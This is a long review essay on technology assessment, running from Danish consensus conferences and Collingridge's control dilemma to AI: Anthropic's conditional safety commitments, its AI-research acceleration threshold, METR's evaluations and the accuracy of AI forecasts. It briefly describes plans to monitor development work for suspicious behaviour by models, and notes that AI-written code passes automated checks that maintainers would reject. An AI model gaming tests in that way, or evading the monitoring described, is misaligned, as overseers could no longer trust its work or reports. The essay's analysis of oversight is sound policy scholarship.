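*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) reported a postal survey of Danish members of parliament and long interviews with some of them. The members were generally appreciative, and several took conference reports down from their office shelves to show that they had them. Their appreciation does not show that the reports changed how they voted. Joss concluded that participation should help parliament make its own assessment, not replace it.

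In 1995 about 35 per cent of Danes had heard of the conferences, a high share for a method of technology assessment. The Board also paid for more than 600 local debates on biotechnology. In 1991 a European Commission study found that a larger share of people understood and supported their country's biotechnology policy in Denmark than elsewhere in Europe. Sclove attributes this to the debates. The policy itself may equally be the cause, since Denmark had some of the strictest rules on gene technology in Europe and cautious people had less to object to.

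Sclove goes further and calls the years after 1995 "something of a natural experiment", because Europe kept its assessment offices while the United States closed the OTA. Europe then moved more cautiously on genetically modified food, regulated chemicals in groups and planned earlier for climate change. This is weak evidence that the offices made the difference, because Europe also had Green parties in government and a food scare over mad cow disease, neither of which depended on an assessment office.

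The method had less effect when nobody in power had asked for it. In 1994 the Science Museum in London and a research council held a conference on plant biotechnology, where 16 lay people put seven key questions to experts, Times Higher Education reported. The panel gave the technology qualified support. A few years later British shoppers turned against genetically modified food anyway, and supermarkets took it off their shelves.

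In 2009 the Danish Board tried the idea worldwide. About 4,000 people in 38 countries discussed climate policy on the same day, and 89 per cent of them wanted rich countries to cut their emissions by at least 25 to 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. Ambassadors discussed the results in the Danish parliament, but the Copenhagen climate summit that December ended without binding targets.

### Constructive technology assessment

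Dutch researchers such as Arie Rip and Johan Schot developed *constructive technology assessment* from the 1980s onwards. Unlike an ordinary assessment, which advises politicians, it is for the people making the technology and takes place while they can still change the design cheaply, which makes it one answer to the control dilemma.

The organiser first works out who will use, sell, regulate or have to live with the product, and brings some of them together with its developers. The group discusses how the product might spread, what people might do with it and who might object. The developers then change the design, and the group meets again when there is a prototype.

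The method is meant to prevent failures like that of the Dutch plan for compulsory smart electricity meters. In 2009 the upper house of the Dutch parliament rejected compulsory meters, largely because readings taken every quarter of an hour would reveal when people were at home, and the government had to make them optional. If privacy specialists had met the engineers while the engineers were deciding how often the meter should send readings, the designers could have dealt with the objection cheaply.

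Consensus conferences sometimes had the same effect unintentionally. In the early 1990s Novo Nordisk, a Danish biotechnology company, rethought its research after a lay panel condemned redesigning animals to suit factory farming but accepted genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases. Another European industrialist told researchers that product developers had learned to foresee some negative reactions and improve their products early.

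However, the developers usually decide whom to invite and whether to listen. A company may use the meetings only to find out how to sell the product, and it has little reason to ask whether the product should exist. Companies also keep early designs secret, and the earlier the group meets, the less its members know about how people will use the product.

### Did the OTA leave out the public?

The success of the Danish method abroad gave critics of the OTA a new argument. Sclove complains that the OTA consulted experts and organised interest groups but never developed a way to find out what ordinary people would think once they knew the facts. Daryl Chubin, a former OTA staff member, called the charge "outrageous" and said the process "was nothing if not participatory". According to Princeton University's archived account, the OTA did take account of differences between technically trained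 and lay citizens.

Chubin and Sclove disagree mainly about what participation means. Chubin meant that every group with an interest in a subject could have its say, while Sclove means participation by people who belong to no such group. He imagines an early study of window screens, private cars and home air conditioning. Consumer groups would have asked about cost, unions about jobs and environmentalists about pollution, but no organisation existed to point out that these inventions together might stop neighbours talking to one another.

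The example is persuasive about interest groups but less so about lay panels, which would have had to foresee the effect. Sclove admits that a lay panel won't necessarily consider indirect effects of this kind.

Sclove is mostly right on the facts. The OTA rarely tried lay participation, though it did give a study of adolescent health a panel of 21 people aged 10 to 19. Fred Wood, another former staff member, called participation by interest groups a bedrock principle but conceded that it could fall short of full balance. He thought a future office should experiment with other forms of participation. The staff's 1993 review found that about a third of the 18 reports it examined did only a poor or fair job of analysing the positions of the groups concerned. Even the OTA's advisory council was partly an afterthought. The Congressional Research Service quotes Daddario telling a 1977 hearing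 that its inventors had been in a hurry to provide some kind of public input.

It is less clear whether this was a fault. Congress created the OTA to inform its members, who consider it their own job to know what voters want. But the Danish parliament expected its Board to encourage public debate from the start.

### Why the Danish Board lost its funding

Sclove also argued that the OTA closed partly because, without citizen participation, it never built a public following that wanted to save it. Soon afterwards, in late 2011, a new centre-left government decided to end the Danish Board's funding, even though the Board had run conferences for more than two decades and a third of the country had heard of them. The Board became a private foundation on 20 June 2012, and now has to raise its own income from local authorities, the European Union and other clients.

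The Danish Board's entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* gives "block politics" as the reason. By this account, the Danish left and right had been talking to each other less for ten years, and members of parliament had asked for far fewer hearings and had less use for independent assessments. The Board's explanation leaves out the possibility that members had stopped finding the work useful. Either way, they had largely stopped asking for it. EPTA now lists Denmark as an associate member, alongside countries such as Japan and the United States.

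Most of the European offices that survived involve members of parliament more closely than the OTA involved members of Congress. French members write the reports themselves, a panel of members of the European Parliament picks its office's studies, and a Bundestag committee decides what the German office does. In Britain, any member can use the office's four-page briefings. This fits the explanation that the OTA closed because too few members of Congress used it.

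The Dutch institute has survived even though, like the Danish Board, it is independent, chooses its own topics and works for the public as well as for parliament. This may be because it belongs administratively to the national academy of sciences. Being close to parliament does not guarantee survival either. The Flemish parliament in Belgium closed its own assessment institute in 2012, and Congress closed the OTA even though its members held every vote on the OTA's board. With so few cases, one can conclude only that regular use by legislators probably helps an office survive.

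### Work on artificial intelligence

The surviving offices have applied their usual formats to AI. The German office published a study of ChatGPT in April 2023, five months after the chatbot's release, so an office known for two-year reports can work quickly when its parliament wants it to. The French office's November 2024 report included recommendations for the international AI summit held in Paris the following February. In January 2025 the British office published two briefings on AI in mental health care, one on its possible benefits and how to deliver them, the other on ethics and regulation.

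These are useful introductions for a busy legislator. But an office with a few analysts and no laboratory can't test an advanced model itself, so it has to rely on published research and the companies that build such models to learn what they can do.

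## Can a technology be governed before its effects are known?

A technology can be partly governed before its effects are known. Nobody can foresee most of what a new technology will do, but people can choose technologies that are easy to change and watch them for trouble, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, recommended in 1980. His advice fails when a harm is permanent, and it is hard to follow when a technology changes faster than anyone can measure it. Some AI companies have tried a different approach, promising in advance what they will do if their models reach a stated capability. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declared that it had reached one of its thresholds, although this required very little action.

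### The control dilemma

Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what is now called the control dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they don't know its effects well enough to say what to change. Once the effects are plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge uses the car as an example. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. That was a real nuisance, and road builders fixed it with tar. The commissioners did not foresee smog, or towns where people can't shop without driving. Even if one of them had guessed these effects, no government would have restricted a new industry on that basis. By the time there was good evidence of them, people had arranged their homes and work around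 the car.

More laboratory study would not have helped much. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that many effects appear only after people have turned a technology into products and used them on a large scale.

The dilemma doesn't always hold. American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923. Two years later, after workers making the additive had died, doctors warned a government conference that lead from exhausts would slowly poison the public. Some people knew enough about the danger early on, but they lost the argument, and the United States started to phase out the additive only in the 1970s. By contrast, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer were already in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world when two chemists described the danger in 1974. Governments still agreed in 1987 to cut production, helped by manufacturers' expectation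 that they would have substitutes to sell.

### Drucker's objection and Collingridge's remedy

The management writer Peter Drucker, who had predicted that technology assessment would be a fiasco, doubted that anyone could know a technology's long-term effects in advance. "The technology impacts which the experts predict almost never occur," he wrote in 1973, as quoted in Drucker Forum's *Peter Drucker and the Two Faces of Technology*. He wanted companies and governments to monitor technologies in use instead of assessing them beforehand.

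Drucker's advice to monitor technologies is sounder than the history he uses to support it. His claim that their effects can "almost never" be predicted is too strong, since Bell described the telephone network quite accurately in 1878. One of Drucker's main examples is also wrong. He claimed that nobody who worked on DDT during the Second World War had thought of spraying it on crops, but the Swiss company that discovered its effect on insects was looking for an agricultural pesticide.

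Collingridge based a theory of decisions on much the same doubt. Ordinary decision theory starts from a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. With a new technology, decision-makers don't even have a complete list. They can't show that a decision is right, but they can find out that it was wrong and correct it. Collingridge therefore argued that they should prefer "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes would show up quickly, do little damage in the meantime and be cheap to fix.

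Suppose a utility expects demand for electricity to rise by 1,200 megawatts over ten years. It can build one big power station for $1.2 billion, or add 100-megawatt units at $125 million each as demand grows. If the forecast is right, the utility needs twelve small units, which cost $1.5 billion, or $300 million more than the big station. If demand rises by only 400 megawatts, it can stop after four units, having spent $500 million instead of $1.2 billion. If these are the only two possibilities and the forecast has probability *p* of being right, the small units cost an average of 1.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 0.5 + *p*, billion dollars. That is more than the cost of the big station only if the utility is more than 70 per cent sure of its forecast.

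Under real ignorance nobody knows *p*, but the calculation shows how confident planners must be to justify an inflexible choice. Many utilities were that confident in the early 1970s. They assumed demand would keep growing as it had, but growth slowed after the oil crisis, and some were left with half-built power stations.

Collingridge argued that technologies become inflexible when they take a long time to build, are large in scale, or have other technologies depending on them. Competition also makes them inflexible, because nobody wants to hold back while a rival goes ahead. Genus and Stirling (2018) found in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later scholars cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. His remedy is more original than the dilemma and deserves more attention.

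Monitoring a technology and keeping decisions about it correctable has gaps. Monitoring can't bring back an extinct species. Somebody also has to forecast which choices will become hard to reverse, though this is usually easier than forecasting all the effects. The car is still a difficult case, because almost every decision could be corrected but their combined result could not. Each driver could have sold the car, and each council could have stopped building roads.

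### Assessment inside the laboratory

In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) wanted to begin earlier, with social scientists working alongside natural scientists and engineers from the start of a research programme. They proposed to study how society had responded to comparable technologies, map who was doing what research, track changing opinions, and bring researchers and citizens together to discuss possible effects. Like Dutch constructive assessment, this was supposed to produce many small corrections while change was still easy, but it focused on publicly funded science instead of companies.

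They got the chance to try it with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. In 2003 Congress required the government's nanotechnology programme to study social questions and consult the public. From 2005 the National Science Foundation funded a centre at Arizona State University, directed by Guston. The centre developed real-time assessment into anticipatory governance, which combined foresight, public engagement, and integration with laboratory work.

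The centre's staff practised foresight by writing short scenes about imaginary products, asking scientists whether the scenes were plausible, and using them to start discussions. Because the scenes were scenarios, nobody could test their accuracy.

The biggest trial of public engagement was the National Citizens' Technology Forum in March 2008. Seventy-four people at six places around the country met in person and online to discuss technologies that might improve healthy people's abilities. The share who thought the benefits would outweigh the risks fell from about four fifths to about two thirds. The discussions seem to have changed some participants' views, but there is little sign that they affected any government decision.

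Integration had more direct results. Erik Fisher, one of the centre's researchers, had spent nearly three years in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, asking its members as they made decisions what they were trying to do, what else they could try, and whom it might affect. The engineers changed some of their materials and safety practices. A later programme sent about ten doctoral students into some twenty laboratories for about twelve weeks each, with similar results. These trials are good evidence that a persistent outsider can get scientists to think about their choices, but they included no comparison laboratories without a visitor. A good safety officer might have suggested most of the changes, and nobody seems to have stopped a line of research.

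The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised this use of foresight in 2007. He thought discussions of nanotechnology tended to start with "if this becomes possible" and slide into treating the possibility as something society had to deal with now. In his view, people then spent their limited attention on imaginary problems, and the speculation made the technology look inevitable.

The choice of subject supports this to some extent, because a method that does without forecasts still needs one to decide which technology social scientists should study. Sarewitz, in *Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, noted that many people expected nanotechnology, information technology, neuroscience and biotechnology to remake society as much as steam power had. Nanotechnology has since turned out to be useful but fairly undramatic. Information technology was on the same list, but the centre was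 funded to study nanotechnology.

### Informing and obliging

Real-time assessment and the OTA shared the weakness that nobody had to act on their findings. American environmental law has some assessments that only inform and some findings that create a duty to act, and the Tellico Dam in Tennessee was subject to both.

Since 1970, federal law has required an environmental impact statement before major projects. The statement must describe the likely effects and the alternatives, and opponents can sue over a poor one, but the agency may go ahead even if it expects damage. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

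The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, started building the Tellico Dam in 1967. In 1972 a court stopped work until the agency wrote an adequate environmental impact statement, and work resumed in 1973 after it had done so. That summer a biologist found a small fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river the dam would flood. The Endangered Species Act, passed that December, barred federal agencies from destroying habitat that an endangered species depends on. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that work on the dam had to stop, although it was nearly complete and had cost more than $100 million.

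So a duty can stop a project that a report only delayed, but it didn't stop this one for long. Congress set up a committee that could grant exemptions, and the committee unanimously refused one, partly because the dam's benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. In 1979 Congress exempted the dam anyway, in a spending bill, and the agency filled the reservoir. The duty held until it burdened people who could change the law. It also depended on a classification that experts could revise. In 2025 biologists concluded that the snail darter isn't a separate species, although the Act can also protect a distinct local population.

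Impact statements still matter, because the threat of a lawsuit gives agencies a reason to change their plans early. But they are slow and long. In the 2010s the average statement took about four and a half years and ran to more than 600 pages. In 2023 Congress set limits of two years and, for most projects, 150 pages. Agencies also put nearly all the effort into predicting effects before construction and very little into checking them afterwards, the reverse of what Collingridge advised.

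### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written for governments by more than 100 experts, describes a similar problem with advanced AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait, AI may cause harm before they act.

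Collingridge assumed that the evidence would come in eventually, but this is less certain with AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One reason is that once a model can do nearly every task in a test, its score no longer shows how much better it is than the last model. This had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests by the summer of 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report.

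Collingridge's standard helps to compare ways of releasing an AI model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add safeguards, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Publishing a model therefore makes mistakes much harder to correct, although they are easier to find because more outsiders can look for them.

### Promises with a trigger

A *conditional commitment*, also called an "if-then" commitment, is a promise to take a stated safety measure if a stated capability or risk appears. Nobody has to predict when the capability will arrive, and the company decides its response before it has a profitable model ready to release. This works only if the threshold is reached before the harm occurs, someone notices when it is crossed, and the company keeps its promise. A statement about the international report, carried by the Australian news agency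 AAP, lists such commitments among the practical approaches to AI safety but describes the frameworks for managing risk as immature, with few quantitative benchmarks.

Anthropic first published a policy of this kind in September 2023. A year later it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because progress might then become too fast for the company to find and fix problems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, sets two conditions, either of which meets the threshold. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration": the company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate they would without significant help from AI, and it must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the difference.

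Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, effective computing grows ninefold. At double the rate, it grows 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year.

This is very hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed Anthropic's unpublished data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. In the example of the ninefold year, that confidence interval corresponds to growth of between 27-fold and about 470-fold, with the threshold of 81 well inside it.

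The baseline is also uncertain, because the policy compares progress with what would have happened without much help from AI, which nobody can observe. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but called this highly uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

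On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace and "what we expect from future models" rather than the performance of its existing models. The day before, it had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the filing was about the company's pace and the safety document was about a single model.

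The word "expect" in the policy sensibly addresses half of the dilemma, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously recognised an acceleration only afterwards. But a trigger based on expectation still depends on a forecast, although the trigger was meant to replace forecasting. Outsiders can't check this forecast because the filing omits the names of the future models and the amount of acceleration the company expects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

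Anthropic had revised the threshold in April and July 2026, and conceded in the July version that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision made the threshold harder to meet by excluding the case where AI help merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. Four months later the company declared that it had crossed the threshold, which counts against any suspicion that it made the revisions to avoid doing so.

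### What the threshold triggered

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish risk reports with outside review. It recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, such as security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

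Earlier versions, which applied until February 2026, went further by committing Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Collingridge listed this kind of competition among the causes of inflexibility. Anthropic's defence may be right, but any company in a race can use it, and a conditional promise matters most when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage.

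Anthropic did retain a promise to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the AI research threshold. Anthropic made a similar promise for the case where all its competitors have strong safety measures. The November announcement was about the company's expected pace, and Anthropic had just said that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether these promises, or the requirement for outside review of heavily redacted reports, apply to any existing model. Zinner said the company was still "evaluating the implications".

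The trigger therefore did not escape the control dilemma. It turned a question about the effects of AI into one about where to put the threshold and how to measure it, and the company that decides whether it has crossed the threshold also bears the consequences of saying so. It was still better than having no threshold. Because Anthropic had written down a number, METR could compare 1.97 with 2 and argue about it in public, and the published list of changes lets anyone see how the promise weakened. But the policy works more like an impact statement than like the Endangered Species Act, since its firmest duties are to assess and report. METR had already used this reporting to challenge Anthropic earlier in the year, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February edition of the report did not adequately support its own conclusion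 that the risk was very low.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, which was more than the policy clearly required (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Because the pause is voluntary, the company can end it as easily as it began it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes laws for all the leading developers, including speed limits on the use of AI to build more powerful AI. One limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

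Such a law would weaken the excuse of competition, at least within the countries that passed it. A fixed wait is also closer to Collingridge's remedy than a threshold based on expected progress, because it gives people time to find a mistake before the next model builds on it. Congress would still have to define "much stronger", so the measurement problem would remain. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These are easier to measure than how fast progress would be without AI assistance, and an inspector could check them every month.

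## Are AI forecasts better than the forecasts of the 1970s?

AI forecasts are easier to check than those of the 1970s, because many forecasters now attach a probability and a date to a precise question and somebody scores the result. The scores show that most of these forecasters have underestimated what AI systems would be able to do. Long-range forecasts still depend on assumptions that few readers notice, and people still mistake scenarios for predictions. Nobody has a good method for forecasting what AI will do to jobs or politics.

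Each of the main methods has a counterpart in the earlier period:

| Earlier method | Present counterpart |
|---|---|
| Delphi panels | Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments |
| Trend extrapolation | Curves of AI capability, such as METR's measure of task length |
| Kahn's scenarios | *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of the near future |
| World3's feedback loops | Models in which AI speeds up AI research |

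### Keeping score

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the score is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely confident mistake scores 1. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25 each time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives an example. In 2022 the institute asked forecasters when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, had given it 2.3 per cent. The experts' score is (0.086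 − 1)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters' is about 0.95.

One terrible score proves little. Somebody who gives 2.3 per cent to 43 unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. But over many questions the Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster privately believes the probability is *q* and announces *p*, the score to expect is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second part is unavoidable uncertainty, and the first disappears only when the forecaster announces what they believe.

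The score also penalises *The Year 2000* for overconfidence. Kahn and Wiener seem to have meant that each of their hundred innovations had roughly a 90 per cent chance of arriving. Only 45 did, so their average score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent throughout.

The forecasting website Metaculus did far better in an early tournament on AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that its users made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions between December 2018 and December 2019. Their average Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.146 on the questions that had resolved. A well-calibrated forecaster who gave every answer 82 per cent confidence would score about the same. The score also depends on how hard the questions were, so good tournaments now compare forecasters with simple rules, such as always predicting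 that nothing will change.

### From Delphi panels to tournaments

Surveys of AI researchers resemble the 1964 RAND study, but without the repeated rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked researchers to date a list of milestones, and noted that those due within ten years would test the experts' reliability. The researchers expected AI to match people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing school essays by 2026, and both happened on time or early.

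Their long-range answers are much less stable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 2,778 researchers, surveyed in October 2023, gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A smaller survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. The researchers were also asked when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, and they put the even chance at 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. A change of wording also moved the answer of RAND's panel on personality drugs by decades.

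The institute's 2022 tournament was closer to Delphi. It asked 169 experts and superforecasters about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online, and then forecast again. Superforecasters and experts held these discussions in separate groups at first and in merged groups later. Unlike a Delphi panel, participants argued with one another directly. The organisers also promised prizes for accuracy on the questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030.

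So far 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate, and seems to have beaten the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The median's accuracy is the best evidence yet for Delphi's central idea, that a group's middle answer is better than most of its members' answers. The results also support Ascher's finding that elaborate methods add little.

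Accuracy on the short questions was almost unrelated to people's beliefs about the long-term risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with more weight given to forecasters who do well. A tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, showed between 2011 and 2015 that tracking accuracy identifies people who are consistently better at forecasting, but it may not identify who is right about 2050.

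The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One of its early reports misdescribed a question that had asked panellists to predict other people's answers. Outside readers spotted the mistake and the institute corrected it, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows.

### Which way the errors go

The errors about AI mostly run in one direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with events, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, AI researchers came next, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Forecasts of the technology for fighting climate change erred the other way:

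| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous unsolved maths problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32 per cent (Todd, 2025) | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
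| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, at the end of 2025 | 88 per cent (survey for 2025) | 81 per cent |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 a kilogram (superforecasters, 2022) | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 320,000 tonnes (superforecasters, 2022) | 10,000 tonnes |

The software row, from a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, shows that not every AI forecast was too low. But respondents to the same survey underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half.

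This is much the same pattern as in *The Year 2000*, where progress kept up with the forecasts only in computing. The rule that technology forecasts are too optimistic still seems to hold outside computing, but people who apply it to AI have made worse forecasts as a result.

Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent speed-up would last, so many people guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. They also misread small scores, missing that on many tests a rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

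The Remote Labor Index shows how misleading a low score can be. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often an AI agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent, which looked like almost total failure. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at its high-effort setting, an increase of about four doublings in 13 months.

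### METR's curve

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known trend curve in AI. METR estimates how long human experts need for each of a set of software tasks, gives AI models the same tasks, and fits a curve of each model's success rate against the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 per cent, so a model with a time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work alone.

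The post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that time horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Anyone extrapolating has to choose which trend to extend. The longest measured time horizon was about five hours at the start of 2026. By the end of the year it would reach a little under 20 hours on the long-run trend, but about 54 hours if it doubled every three and a half months.

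Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls a January forecast of 24 hours. Within seven weeks METR had measured a new model at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked there, was guessing more than 100 by December. The measurement's 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve most of the longest tasks at least some of the time. Extrapolations therefore start from the latest and least reliable point on the curve.

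Equal steps along the time-horizon curve aren't equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

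The biggest doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half the AI-written code that passed the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified. Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update of METR's measurements included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

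Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of task length based on METR's curve with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates are 33 times the task length OpenAI reports and 41 times Google's. On a curve that doubles every four months, however, a factor of 33 is a delay of only about 20 months, and the delay would stay the same if both curves rose at the same rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, but the evidence for that covers only June to October.

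### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published a trend that doesn't depend on a set of tasks. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Its *perplexity* measures how uncertain its predictions still are. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. The *loss* is the logarithm of the perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

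Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the company's own computer code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2 per cent a year before the bend and about 14 per cent a year after it. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

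One possible cause of the bend is that AI had begun to speed up OpenAI's research. gw (2026) suggests another in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is a one-time catch-up, and extending it would greatly overestimate later progress. OpenAI's 13 data points can't show which explanation is right, because the curve would bend in about the same place under either.

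A sevenfold change in the loss trend also doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not proportional to it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

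Forecasters have at least become better at testing whether a trend has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to past results and judged each by how well it predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributed to models that reason step by step. This is a fairer test than World3's fit to data from 1900 to 1970. But *General capability and capabilities generally* warns that such measures may share a flaw, because AI developers train their models with the same tests in mind.

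### Models of AI-accelerated research

Several groups now model a feedback loop like the ones in World3. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI. A second loop restrains the first, because each improvement is usually harder to find than the last.

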